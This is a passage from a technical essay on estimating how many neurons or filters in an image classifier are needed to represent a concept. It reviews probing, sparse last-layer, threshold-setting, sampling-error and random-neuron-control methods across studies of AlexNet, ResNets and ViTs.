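In the fifth layer before further training, reaching 90% of full performance takes between 2.5 and 15 times as many filters as reaching 50%, depending on the class. The ranking of classes by number of filters needed also differs between the two levels. Aeroplanes and cows both need 15 filters for 50%, but aeroplanes need 40 for 90% and cows need 100. A low count at 50% is therefore a poor guide to how widely information about a class is spread across a layer.

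Further training lowered the 90% count in the fifth layer for 13 classes, left it unchanged for six and raised it for dogs. At 50%, the count rose for four classes, including motorbikes, where it went from 3 to 10. An increase doesn't necessarily mean that the filters became less useful, because the threshold is a share of the full score, which also changes with training.

Another measurement helps explain why the last hidden layer changed more. For each neuron, Agrawal and colleagues computed the entropy of the class labels among its strongest responses, weighting each label by the strength of the response. The entropy is low if the neuron responds mainly to one class. Averaged over the most selective tenth of the neurons in each layer, it fell with further training by 5.8% in the fifth layer and 20.6% in the last hidden layer. When neurons are more selective, fewer of them should be needed,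 and after the training a single neuron in the last hidden layer was enough to reach half of full performance for 18 of the 20 classes.

The entries of 40 in that layer may be unreliable. Before further training, eight classes have a 90% count of exactly 40 and none has a higher count, so 40 may have been the largest set size tried.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared the 50 top-ranked filters of each class in the fifth layer. They found little overlap between classes, though related classes were more likely to share filters. Two random sets of 50 filters out of 256 would share 19.5% of their filters on average. The observed average cannot be much lower, because the 20 classes have 1,000 places in their sets and only 256 filters to fill them. Even if the filters were spread as evenly as possible, with each in three or four sets, two classes would share 15.4% of their filters on average.

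They took the small overlap as further evidence of a distributed code. This evidence seems weak, since a layer with separate grandmother cells for each class could also show small overlap. The counts are better evidence because they show that one filter is rarely enough.

### More than a thousand concepts

Fong and Vedaldi applied the same idea in 2018 to a much larger and more varied list of concepts. They used Broden, a collection of over 60,000 images in which people had labelled scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. After dropping eight scenes without test examples, they had 1,189 concepts. For each one, they trained a linear classifier on the filters' average activations, sampling images with and without the concept equally often. Then they kept the *k* filters with the largest absolute weights and learned new weights and a new constant using only those filters.

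In AlexNet's fifth layer, accuracy for most kinds of concept levelled off by 50 filters. Scenes came close to their best accuracy with around 15, possibly because a scene fills the whole picture, so averaging over positions loses less than it does for a small object. These numbers are less precise than the counts for PASCAL because they come from curves averaged over many concepts, with no fixed threshold. Some concepts may still improve after the average has levelled off.

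Fong and Vedaldi also trained classifiers to mark the pixels that belonged to a concept, for the 682 concepts with suitable labels. They treated a filter as active wherever its activation was in its top 0.5%, and learned a weight for each active filter. They scored each classifier by dividing the area shared by the marked and true regions by the area covered by either. They found peaks at 16 filters for objects and 128 for colours, besides the peak at 8 for materials and parts.

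This doesn't make finding an object's outline easier than recognising that the object is present. In principle, adding filters can't make the classifier worse on the training pictures, because it can give the extra filters a weight of zero. The drop in performance after 8 filters for materials and parts therefore means that training failed to find the best weights or that the weights worked less well on new pictures. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the drop to unstable training. If they are right, the peak at 8 depends partly on the training method and may underestimate how many filters carry useful information.

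Colours seem simpler than objects but needed far more filters. Deeper layers improved performance on most kinds of concept, but not on colours. The fifth layer probably keeps only a little information about colour, spread across many filters, so a classifier has to combine them.

For 133 concepts in the fifth layer, the best single filter classified pictures more accurately than all 256 together. Of these concepts, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples, and all but one had fewer than 100. The cause is overfitting. A linear classifier on *k* neurons can separate any *k* + 1 pictures, however they are labeled, unless their activations all lie on one hyperplane. With 256 filters, it can perfectly separate 20 pictures of a rare concept from 200 others even if the labels are random, so perfect accuracy on those pictures is no evidence that it will classify new ones correctly.

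Overfitting can also make a count too low. Suppose a classifier on all 256 filters would score 90% with plenty of data but overfits and scores 70%. A threshold of nine tenths of full performance then drops from 81% to 63%, and a smaller set of filters can reach it.

How a network was trained may also matter. Fong and Vedaldi tested AlexNets that had trained without human labels, for example by tracking objects through videos. In these networks, combining filters improved the marking of pixels five- to sixfold over the best single filter, compared with two- to fourfold in networks trained on labelled classes. Training with labels seems to concentrate more of the information about a concept in single filters.

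In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) tested the figure of 16 filters on six newer networks, including the image classifiers MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, ViT and Swin and the object detectors YOLOv5 and DETR. They used all the neurons in a layer, 16 of them, or just one to mark objects such as cars, cats and people. Sixteen neurons generally did worse than the whole layer, and one neuron did worst.

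So the figure of 16 does not apply to objects in general. The size of the shortfall is harder to interpret, because Mikriukov and colleagues describe the small version as the full classifier with all but its 16 most important weights set to zero. If they did not retrain those 16 weights, the weights were still suited to use with the rest of the layer, as in the brightness example.

They also found that one concept can cover several patterns of activation. In both detectors, cars separated into nearby, middle-distance and distant groups. A single linear classifier for "car" has to cover all three, so it may well need more neurons than a classifier for only nearby cars.

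### Final layers with few connections

The experiments so far train one classifier for each concept, but a network's last layer chooses among all its classes at once. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) replaced this layer in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They left the neurons unchanged and trained a new last layer with a penalty that drives most of its weights to exactly zero. In the original layer, all 2,048 neurons feed into each of the 1,000 classes.

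The penalty is called the elastic net. For a single output, with *yₙ* as the label of picture *n* and *N* pictures in all, training minimises

(1/2N) Σₙ (yₙ − b − Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ(xₙ))² + λ [α Σᵢ |wᵢ| + ½(1 − α) Σᵢ wᵢ²]

The first part measures the classifier's errors, and the bracket is a penalty that measures the size of its weights. For classification, an error based on the predicted probabilities replaces the squared error. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between its two terms.

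It is easiest to see why weights become exactly zero if the neurons are uncorrelated and both activations and labels have mean 0 and variance 1. If *r* is the correlation between a neuron's activation and the label, the best weight has the same sign as *r*, and its size is

|w| = max(0, |r| − λα) / (1 + λ(1 − α))

With α = 1 and λ = 0.2, a neuron with a correlation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.3, while a neuron with a correlation of 0.15 gets a weight of 0. Lowering λ adds more neurons, starting with the most useful. The penalty therefore selects the neurons and fits their weights in one step, without a separate ranking.

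The balance between the two terms affects how the method counts copies. If two identical neurons share a total weight *w*, the sum of absolute values is *w* however they split it. The sum of squares is *w*² if one neuron has all the weight, but only *w*²/2 if each has half, so the squared term keeps both copies in the classifier. Wong and colleagues consider this grouping of similar neurons an advantage, and it does make the solution more stable. But it is a drawback when estimating how many neurons are needed, because one copy would have been enough.

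They trained a series of layers, ranging from no connections to nearly all of them, and chose the one with the fewest connections that still came within 5% of the best accuracy on held-out pictures. On ImageNet, the chosen layer used about 20 neurons per class and had an accuracy of 72.2% on the test pictures, compared with 74.0% for the original layer.

The figure of 20 is an average over classes. Each class also has its own 20 neurons, so keeping only those for "tabby" would damage the 999 other scores that the tabby score has to exceed. The result is therefore not directly comparable with a keep-only test or with the single-class counts for AlexNet.

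The count also depends on how the network was trained. Wong and colleagues made another sparse layer for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input images. This layer used 39 neurons per class on average, with 57.7% accuracy.

### Information held and information used

These experiments also let us compare what neurons could contribute with what the original layer gets from them. For every class, Wong and colleagues kept only the ten largest weights, both in the original last layer and in the sparse one. In a separate test, they removed only those ten. The table gives accuracy in percent.

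| Network | Original layer: all | Top 10 | Without top 10 | Sparse layer: all | Top 10 | Without top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| Wider network, ImageNet | 77.1 | 72.4 | 48.8 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 0.9 |
| Resistant ResNet-50, ImageNet | 61.2 | 29.0 | 34.7 | 60.0 | 45.8 | 19.8 |
| ResNet-50, ten kinds of place | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |

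In the first row, ten neurons per class give 58.5% with the original weights and 69.8% with the new ones, although the earlier layers are the same. The neurons hold more information than the original layer's ten largest weights can extract. Some of the gain may come from choosing different neurons, since each layer has its own top ten, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of better weights. In the wider network the gap is only about one percentage point, so the original weights were already nearly as good.

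The same paper has a more extreme example, a language model that classified sentences as positive or negative, where guessing would be right half the time. It scored 53.1% with only the five largest weights of its original layer, and 91.3% with those five removed. With only the five largest weights of the sparse layer, it scored 90.4%. Five neurons contained almost all the information needed for the task, but the original layer based its decision on hundreds of others.

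A sparse refitted layer is unsuitable for a removal test because the penalty makes it dependent on a few neurons that the original layer could partly do without. In the columns without the top ten, where ten weights per class are removed, the sparse layer's accuracy on ImageNet falls to 10.8%, compared with 55.2% for the original. In the row for ten kinds of place, removal reduces the sparse layer's accuracy to chance and lowers the original's by about two points.

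To test whether the neurons selected by a refitted classifier are also enough for the network, researchers can put them back into it. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, did this with a VGG16 trained to recognise 16 ImageNet classes. Its last convolutional layer produces 8,192 activations, counting each position of a filter separately. They trained a decision tree on these activations. At each fork, the tree computes a weighted sum of a few of them and goes left or right depending on the sign, until it reaches a class.

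The selected tree used 1,366 of the 8,192 activations and misclassified 7.9% of the test pictures, compared with 6.8% for the original network. Setting all the other activations to zero in the original network, without changing its weights, left it able to classify pictures about as well as before. In this case, the activations the tree used were also sufficient for the original classifier.

This is a good check because, as Hada and colleagues acknowledge, studying a substitute may reveal only how the substitute works. However, 1,366 is an upper bound for all 16 classes together, and a separate set for each class would probably be smaller. The check also shows that the network can classify images using only the kept activations, but not that it normally uses no others.

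The type of classifier also affects the count. A sparser tree of the same kind reached a test error of 9.6% with only 408 activations. An ordinary decision tree, which compares a single activation with a cut-off at each fork, used 619 and had an error of 21.2%. An ordinary tree can combine evidence only by adding forks, so it is a poor measure of what a group of neurons holds jointly.

### When the neurons change too

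A refitted classifier describes the original network's neurons only if those neurons stay the same. Some researchers deliberately change them to make a classifier that people can follow. *Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) limits the last layer to an average of five neurons per class, partly because of psychological evidence that people can consider about seven things at once.

The method first selects the connections with the solver that Wong and colleagues developed. It then fixes the pattern of connections and continues training the rest of the network, so that the neurons adapt to the few classes they connect to. This further training made a substantial difference for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

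| Last layer | Accuracy before adapting the neurons | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Original layer, all 2,048 neurons for every class | 76.1% | – |
| Five per class, from 2,048 neurons | 62.2% | 76.7% |
| Five per class, from a shared pool of 50 | 44.8% | 72.8% |

The threshold, nine tenths of the original accuracy, is 68.5%. With five neurons per class, accuracy is 62.2% before the neurons adapt and 76.7% afterwards. Adapting the neurons produces a different network with the same layout, so only the 62.2% applies to the original ResNet-50. This method therefore needed more than five neurons per class to reach the threshold in the original network.

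The pool can be as small as 50 neurons because the classes share them. With 1,000 classes and five connections each, the average neuron serves 100 classes. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five neurons out of 50, so each class can have a different set. Before the neurons adapt, those sets work badly, because the original training did not require any 50 neurons to be useful for every class.

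Five neurons did much better on a task with fewer classes. Norrenbrock and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish 200 species of birds with 86.6% accuracy. An average of five neurons per species gave 81.8% before any adaptation, more than nine tenths of the original accuracy. They also trained a version with an added term that rewards neurons for responding to different parts of the picture. It had the same original accuracy, but five neurons per species gave 84.0%. If the threshold is 95% of the original accuracy, or 82.3%, five neurons per species are enough in the second network but not in the first. Two networks with the same original accuracy can therefore need different numbers of neurons.

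After adaptation, accuracy on the specialised image collections changed little unless there were fewer than five neurons per class. This gives some support to five as an estimate of the minimum a network needs per class when it is trained to work with few neurons.

The newer versions make the last layer even simpler. In *QPM* (2025), every weight in the last layer is either 0 or 1, and every class has the same number of neurons, typically five, so a class score is the sum of those neurons' activations. There are also fewer neurons than classes, so classes have to share them. An optimisation program selects the neurons and assigns them to classes, and further training adapts them to the assignment.

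*MonoQPM* (2026) describes the selection in more detail. The program favours neurons whose activations correlate with a class, but also encourages differences among the neurons it selects, which should reduce the problem of copies. The assignments then stay fixed while the neurons adapt to their classes. In both systems, the researchers choose the limit of five beforehand and train the network to work within it, so the limit doesn't measure how many neurons an ordinary classifier needs.

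## Setting the accuracy threshold

An ordinary network has no preset number of neurons for each concept, so the count depends on the score that a set of neurons has to reach. To identify cows, for example, Agrawal and colleagues needed 15 of AlexNet's fifth-layer filters for 50% of full performance and 100 for 90%.

### The rules in use

A fixed accuracy, say 90%, suits practical questions such as how many neurons a good enough cat detector needs. Every layer and network has to reach the same level, so the counts are comparable, but a weak layer may never reach it. The score also has to account for false positives. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* confirms a neuron's label if the neuron is active for at least 80% of the matching pictures. A neuron labeled "field" passed at 93.75%, but it was also active for 74.96% of the other pictures, so its balanced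 accuracy is only 59%. A neuron labeled "snow, mountain" passed at exactly 80% but has a higher balanced accuracy of 70%.

When the threshold is a fraction of full performance, the number of neurons needed to reach it measures how concentrated a layer's information about a concept is. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) call this fraction a "user-defined tolerance level". They trained linear classifiers on random sets of neurons from the last hidden layer of a ResNet50. On CIFAR-10, a tenth of the neurons (about 205) reached 90% of full performance, while their example of coming within 5% of full performance used a fifth (about 410).

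When the threshold is a percentage of each network's own accuracy, a better network has to reach a higher accuracy. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) found that this affected their results in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, where they counted the adjustable dimensions a network needs in training rather than neurons. Across 20 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the count varied fivefold when each network had to reach 90% of its own usual accuracy, but only 1.52-fold when they used a single baseline of 50% accuracy for all of them. A ResNet needed 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions to meet the threshold based on the accuracy of LeNet, an older and weaker network, and 20,000 to 50,000 to meet the threshold based on its own.

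A margin below full performance, such as the 5% that Wong and colleagues allowed, suits someone who wants to remove neurons without a noticeable loss. But "within 5%" is ambiguous. If full accuracy is 70%, the threshold could be 65% (five percentage points lower) or 66.5% (lower by 5% of 70%).

Other researchers plot the score against *k* and look for where the curve flattens, which should be where adding neurons stops helping. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) plots such curves for a language model choosing between singular and plural verbs. It describes about 100 neurons as enough to control the choice, and about 200 as giving near-perfect scores.

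The point where a curve flattens also depends on how one measures its slope. In the earlier model of noisy neurons, with *D* = 1 and no correlation, a tenth neuron raises accuracy by just under one percentage point, so a researcher who stops when one more neuron adds less than a point would report 9. Doubling the set from 16 to 32 neurons adds two points, and doubling again to 64 adds only 0.2, so a researcher who stops when doubling adds less than a point would report 32.

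Dhamdhere and colleagues avoided a threshold by ablating the top filters for a single picture until the network's label for it changed. Only 3 of 100 pictures needed more than 10 ablations. But each count applies to only one picture, and a picture that the network barely classifies as a cat may change label after very little damage.

There is no principled reason to prefer 90% to 85% or 95% in any of these rules. Li and colleagues chose 90% after looking at their curves. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025), a paper on a method for estimating treatment effects, acknowledges that its own threshold has no principled basis either and compares it to the conventional 5% significance level.

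A better reason to set the threshold below 100% is that the count is more stable there. When Li and colleagues required performance statistically indistinguishable from the original, the count varied widely, because near the top of a curve a tiny change in accuracy greatly shifts the point where the curve crosses the threshold. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) likewise treats their accuracy threshold as a way to make an idealised definition robust enough for practical use.

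### Correcting for chance

Suppose a layer has a full accuracy of 0.95 on a task where guessing gives 0.5, so the layer gains 0.45 over chance. To keep 90% of that gain, a set of neurons has to reach 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.905. A threshold of 90% of full accuracy would be lower, at 0.855, and would keep only 79% of the gain.

The rule fails at 50% of full performance because the threshold is then 0.475, which is below chance. With every neuron in the layer set to a constant, the network gives the same answer for every picture and scores 0.5, so the required number of neurons is zero.

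In general, if *A* is full performance and *c* is chance level, a share *g* of the gain corresponds to the threshold

t = c + g(A − c)

If a researcher instead asks for a fraction *f* of full performance, the share of the gain that a set can lose and still pass is

1 − g = (1 − f) × A / (A − c)

In the example, the factor *A*/(*A* − *c*) is 2.1, so a 10% allowance lets a set lose 21% of the gain and still pass. For a layer with a full accuracy of 0.7, the factor is 3.5 and the allowed loss is 35%. With 1,000 equally common classes, chance is 0.001, so the correction hardly matters.

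The table applies several rules to the layer with a full accuracy of 0.95. The last column gives the number of neurons needed in the model with *D* = 1 and no correlation.

| Rule | Threshold | Share of the gain over chance | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of full performance | 0.475 | below zero | 0 |
| 50% of the gain | 0.725 | 50% | 2 |
| 90% of full performance | 0.855 | 79% | 5 |
| Fixed accuracy of 90% | 0.900 | 89% | 7 |
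| 95% of full performance | 0.9025 | 89% | 7 |
| 90% of the gain | 0.905 | 90% | 7 |
| Within one point of full performance | 0.940 | 98% | 10 |

Correcting for chance can change whether a set of neurons passes the threshold. Bau and colleagues' top 20 neurons for "ski resort" scored 77.7%, compared with 81.4% for the whole layer. They pass a threshold of 95% of full accuracy but fail one of 90% of the gain over chance (50%), because they keep only 88% of that gain.

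Research on language models has adopted the corrected version. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a task, define

faithfulness = [m(kept parts) − m(nothing kept)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing kept)]

where *m* is the difference between the model's raw scores for the right answer and for a wrong one. A value of 0 means that the kept parts recover nothing, and 1 means that they recover everything. Arora and colleagues apply the same formula to single neurons, and also to the model without the top neurons, where a result near 0 shows that the model depends on them. One advantage is that the floor is measured, not assumed.

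The score expected from random guessing depends on the metric. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) tests whether an AI model can predict which of ten images will activate a neuron, when five of them do. Random guessing on this test has an expected accuracy of 0.5 and an expected F1 of 0.4865.

For average precision, the chance level is roughly the concept's share of the test pictures. If 5% of the pictures show cats and full performance is 0.60, a threshold at half of full performance (0.30) requires 45% of the gain over chance, and one at nine tenths (0.54) requires 89%. Setting the threshold as a fraction of full performance, without correcting for chance, is therefore nearly right for rare concepts, which is why Agrawal and colleagues could use a 50% level without getting counts of zero.

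A threshold set at a fraction of full performance works less well for common concepts. If a concept appears in 40% of the pictures and full performance is 0.80, half of full performance is 0.40, which is exactly chance. People are by far the most common class in PASCAL, which may be one reason a single filter was enough for "person" at the 50% level. Agrawal and colleagues plotted the performance of a random filter alongside the best five for each class, but they didn't subtract the random filter's performance when computing the counts.

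### Sampling error

A test on a limited number of pictures gives only an estimate of a set's accuracy. If the true accuracy on cats is *p* and the test includes *n* cats, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 50 cats and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/50) = 0.042, or about four percentage points. If a set of neurons identifies 45 of the 50 cats, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 79% to 96%.

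An error of this size can move the crossing point a long way. If the test cats are easy to identify and the whole curve is four points too high, it crosses 90% where the true accuracy is 86%. If they are hard and the curve is four points too low, it crosses 90% where the true accuracy is 94%. In the model of noisy neurons with *D* = 1, this has the following effect.

| Correlation between neurons | Count if the curve is 4 points too high | True count at 90% | Count if the curve is 4 points too low |
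|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 18 | 264 |

The last number is so large because correlated noise limits accuracy to about 94%, so the curve is almost flat there.

Some researchers use the standard error as the margin. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes this "one-standard-error method", which chooses the simplest model that scores no more than one standard error below the best. Applied to neurons, it finds the smallest set whose accuracy on the available pictures is not clearly different from the whole layer's. This margin is less arbitrary than a flat 5%, but it makes the count depend on the size of the test. If the whole layer is 95% accurate and the neurons are uncorrelated, the method gives 8 neurons with 50 test cats and 11 with 5,000.

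The method also doesn't account for testing all the sets on the same pictures. Suppose the whole layer identifies 45 of 50 cats, and a smaller set identifies 43 of those 45 and no others. The smaller set scores 86%, which is just within one standard error (4.2 points) of the whole layer's 90%. But the two differ on only two pictures, so the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points. The four-point gap is 1.4 times that, so the smaller set would fail a one-standard-error rule based on the difference.

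*Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) reports this problem in nuclear physics, where the task is to choose how many resonances to include in a model. The original one-standard-error rule gave far too few resonances, while a modified rule that accounts for the shared data gave an excellent estimate of the number.

Testing many values of *k* and reporting the first that passes biases the count downwards. A set of neurons with a true accuracy of 85% has a 22% chance of identifying at least 45 of 50 cats, and testing more sets just below the threshold makes a lucky pass more likely. Choosing *k* on one group of pictures and measuring the chosen set's score on another avoids this bias. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) selects neurons using 70% of the pictures and keeps the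 rest for validation. Mueller and colleagues use separate data for finding the important parts, tuning the method and public testing, plus a test set that entrants never see.

### Coarse grids, falling curves and averages

The values of *k* that researchers try limit how precise a count can be, so a count of 80 in AlexNet could mean anything from 51 to 80. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which uses neurons to detect false statements by language models, doubles the number of neurons each time, from 4 to 256, so a count of 128 could mean as few as 65.

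*Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) also uses doubling, to find how many trainable dimensions reach 90% of full performance. For one task, three repetitions gave 16,384, 8,192 and 8,192. These results agree "within a factor of 2", but a doubling grid can't show a smaller disagreement. It is still a good start, provided the researcher then tests more values around the point where performance crosses the threshold, as Li and colleagues did.

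The score can also fall as *k* grows. In VGG-19, for example, Meyes and colleagues improved accuracy by ablating some filters. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which prunes simulated networks based on maps of real nervous systems, also has to allow for neurons that are harmless to remove individually but not together. The search method therefore affects the answer. In a model of walking, one search reached a set of 148 neurons after 66 to 97 tests, while another still had 221 neurons after 400 tests.

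If a curve crosses the threshold several times, the first crossing may be a fluke. A stricter count is the smallest *k* from which the score never drops below the threshold again:

K_stable = min { k : s(Tⱼ) ≥ t for every j ≥ k }

A large gap between this count and the ordinary required count suggests that the curve is noisy or that some neurons reduce accuracy. Accuracy with all neurons may also be a poor reference if the curve peaks at a smaller number. *Noise estimation of SDE from a single data trajectory* (2025), which selects terms for equations, instead uses the best score at any size as its reference and chooses the smallest size that scores within one standard error of it.

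Averages over classes can hide most of the variation. For the fifth layer before further training, Agrawal and colleagues' counts at the 90% level average 48.5 but range from 15 to 100. The result also depends on whether the counts or the accuracy curves are averaged. If half the classes go from chance to full performance at 10 neurons and the other half at 100, the average count is 55, which matches no class, while the average curve doesn't reach 90% of the gain until 100. Nanda and colleagues warn that dropping neurons can also widen the gaps in accuracy between classes, which a single overall score would not reveal.

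### ESSI, a rule from 2026

*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) sets the count automatically. Its method looks for sparse autoencoder features that represent a named object in SDXL-Turbo, an image generator, but the counting rule would also work for neurons in a classifier.

For each of 20 objects, Baker generates 25 images and uses a segmentation model to mark which patches show the object. ESSI then ranks the features by how much larger a share of total activation they have on the object than on the other 19 objects. It trains a linear classifier, or probe, to separate patches inside the object from patches outside it, and tests the probe on the 20% of images held out from training. The number of features is

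k = min { k ≤ K : accuracy(top k) ≥ 0.95 × accuracy(all features) }

where *K* is 64, or the number of features with a positive ranking score if that is smaller. If no set passes, ESSI uses *K*, so a result of 64 may mean that the threshold was out of reach. (The paper's introduction describes the target as 95% accuracy, which is a stricter rule.)

ESSI finds *k* by binary search. It tests a value near the middle of the range, discards the half that shouldn't contain the answer, and repeats, which takes about six tests instead of up to 64. This assumes that accuracy never falls as *k* grows. If 8 features pass, 16 fail and 32 pass, the search may test 32 and then 16, continue only above 16, and never test 8. Baker acknowledges the assumption and logs every *k* tested so that others can check it, but the log would not show a dip or an early pass at the values the search skipped.

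The threshold does not correct for chance, and the accuracy is not balanced across classes. If an object covers 20% of the patches, a probe that always answers "no" is right 80% of the time. With a full accuracy of 96%, the threshold is 91.2%, which requires only 70% of the improvement over that probe. If the object covers 5% of the patches or less, always answering "no" is enough to pass. The held-out set is also small, with only five images per object. These images contain many patches, but patches from the same image tend to resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent examples.

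Baker doesn't report how many features ESSI chose or how thresholds other than 95% compare. For six objects, including cats, the number was probably eight or fewer. Baker also tested optimal sparse probing, a method from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) that looks for the best set of features of each size instead of following a ranking, and limited it to eight features. When the features are used to insert any of these six objects into other images, the two methods' scores match to three decimal places at all three strengths tested, so they probably chose the same features.

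Baker does test whether the chosen features are useful for editing images. One measure averages how often an edit removes the target object and how often it preserves the other objects. With automatically chosen edit strengths, ESSI scored 0.833. SAeUron, which chooses the number of features by generating images and scoring the results, scored 0.850 but needed about 9,000 times as much computation to select the features. The 95% rule thus finds a workable set of features with little computation, though the experiment doesn't show that 90% or 99% would have been worse.

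### Reporting the whole curve

Giving the neuron count at only one accuracy threshold leaves out most of what the experiment measured. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that adding connections can make its circuits, the parts of a language model that perform a task, as accurate as desired, so a circuit's size means little without its target accuracy.

Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and compute the area under the curve, so they don't have to choose a target. They also compute the area between the curve and 1, which penalises a circuit both for exceeding the whole model's score and for falling short of it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that used both measures.

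The areas are good for comparing ranking methods but poor for counting neurons. Half of the area comes from sizes between 50% and 100%, where faithfulness usually changes little. In a layer of 512 neurons, if faithfulness jumped from 0 to 1 at 5 neurons, the area would be 0.99. If it jumped at 20 neurons, four times as many, the area would still be 0.96.

For counting, researchers should publish the curve for each class, with *k* on a logarithmic scale and lines for chance and full performance, so that readers can apply whichever threshold suits their question. Each point on the curve needs an interval, as does any count read from it. Bootstrapping can provide both. Researchers resample the test pictures with replacement to make a new test set of the same size, recompute the curve and the point where it crosses the threshold, and repeat this many times. Li and colleagues used 50 bootstrap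 samples to estimate how much their crossing point varied. If some of the resampled curves never reach the threshold, the upper end of the interval may have to be reported as "not reached". For the correlated neurons in the sampling example, a test on 50 cats could easily give a count of 18 with an upper end of "not reached".

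## Checking the count against random neurons

Even if 20 of a layer's 512 neurons are enough to identify cats, another 20 picked at random might do almost as well, so this result alone doesn't justify calling the first 20 the network's cat neurons. To check, researchers run the same test on sets of *k* neurons drawn at random from the same layer, which is called the random-*k* control. For a fair comparison, the control has to use the same pictures, replacement value and type of classifier as the main test.

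### Reading the gap

Let K_random be the smallest *k* at which random sets reach the threshold on average:

K_random = min { k : average of s(R) over random sets R of k neurons ≥ t }

The model of noisy neurons can help interpret the gap between K_random and the required count. If the neurons are uncorrelated and the classifier weights them optimally, the squares of their discriminabilities add up, and the sum must reach 10.8 for a balanced accuracy of 95%. The three layers below each have 512 neurons and a required count of 11.

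| Discriminability of the neurons | Required count at 95% | K_random at 95% | Accuracy of 11 random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* = 1 for all 512 | 11 | 11 | 95% |
| *D* = 1 for 20, 0.3 for the rest | 11 | about 90 | 72% |
| *D* = 1 for 20, 0 for the rest | 11 | about 290 | 57% |

In the first layer, the top 11 neurons are no better than any other 11. In the third, only 20 neurons respond differently to cats, and a random set must contain more than half the layer to include enough of them. We cannot distinguish these cases from the required count alone. The gap between top-ranked and random sets is most informative at small *k*, because a large random set includes many of the top-ranked neurons.

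One random set may be unusually good or bad, so the control needs many. *NeuroActiSep* uses 250 random sets at each size, each with the same number of neurons from each layer as the selected set. If none of the 250 does as well as the top-*k* set, the usual estimate of the probability that a random set would do as well is 1/251, or 0.4%. With five random sets, the estimate would be 1/6, or 17%.

On one collection of trivia questions, the selected neurons beat the random average in all three language models at every size. On other data, the advantage lasted up to 64 neurons in one model and up to 128 in another, and the third showed none. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) also looks for neurons that reveal false medical statements by language models. Random sets of neurons ranked a true and a false statement in the correct order 76–86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The lists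 of the top 50 neurons from two ways of measuring activation had only one to four neurons in common.

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), a study of brain recordings, adds a curve for the *k* lowest-ranked neurons. The same curve would be useful for image classifiers, because if the lowest-ranked neurons do as well as random ones, the ranking probably separates only the very top neurons from the rest.

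### Diffused redundancy

Nanda and colleagues ran the most extensive test of random neurons in image networks. Their 30 networks included VGG16, several ResNets and two sizes of ViT, and were trained on either the usual ImageNet or a larger version with about 21,000 classes. As in the ResNet50 example used for thresholds, the researchers trained linear classifiers on random sets of neurons from the last hidden layer, with five sets of each size. The tasks were to classify images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), and to identify 102 kinds of flower and 37 breeds of cat and dog.

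Their measure of "diffused redundancy" is the share of the layer that a researcher can discard at random:

DR = 1 − K_random / d

The table converts these shares into numbers of neurons, for networks trained on the usual ImageNet. The threshold is 90% of full performance.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 384 | 115 | 192 | 192 | 77 |
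| ViT-S/32 | 384 | 115 | 192 | 192 | 115 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 102 | 256 | 256 | 51 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 205 | 1,024 | 1,638 | 205 |
| Wide ResNet50 | 2,048 | 102 | 410 | 1,024 | 102 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 205 | 819 | 819 | 205 |

On CIFAR-10, the share of the layer needed ranges from 5% to 30%, but the number of neurons ranges only from 102 to 205. The entries are coarse, and the tests seem to include no size between 50% and 80% of the layer, so the ResNet50's true number for flowers could be anywhere from 1,025 to 1,638.

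Nanda and colleagues suggest that flowers and CIFAR-100 need more neurons because they have more classes. Similarity to the network's original training data probably matters too. The 37 pet breeds need about as few neurons as the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and ImageNet, on which the network was trained, contains many breeds of dog.

Some training choices greatly changed how many random neurons a network needed. Networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to their input needed fewer. Those trained on the larger ImageNet also needed fewer, by an amount that varied with the task. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, should encourage redundancy, but varying its strength from 0.1 to 0.8 had almost no effect. A penalty on correlations between neurons also had almost no effect. ResNet50s trained with a narrower last hidden layer needed a larger share of that layer's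 neurons, and with only eight neurons in the layer, they needed practically all of them.

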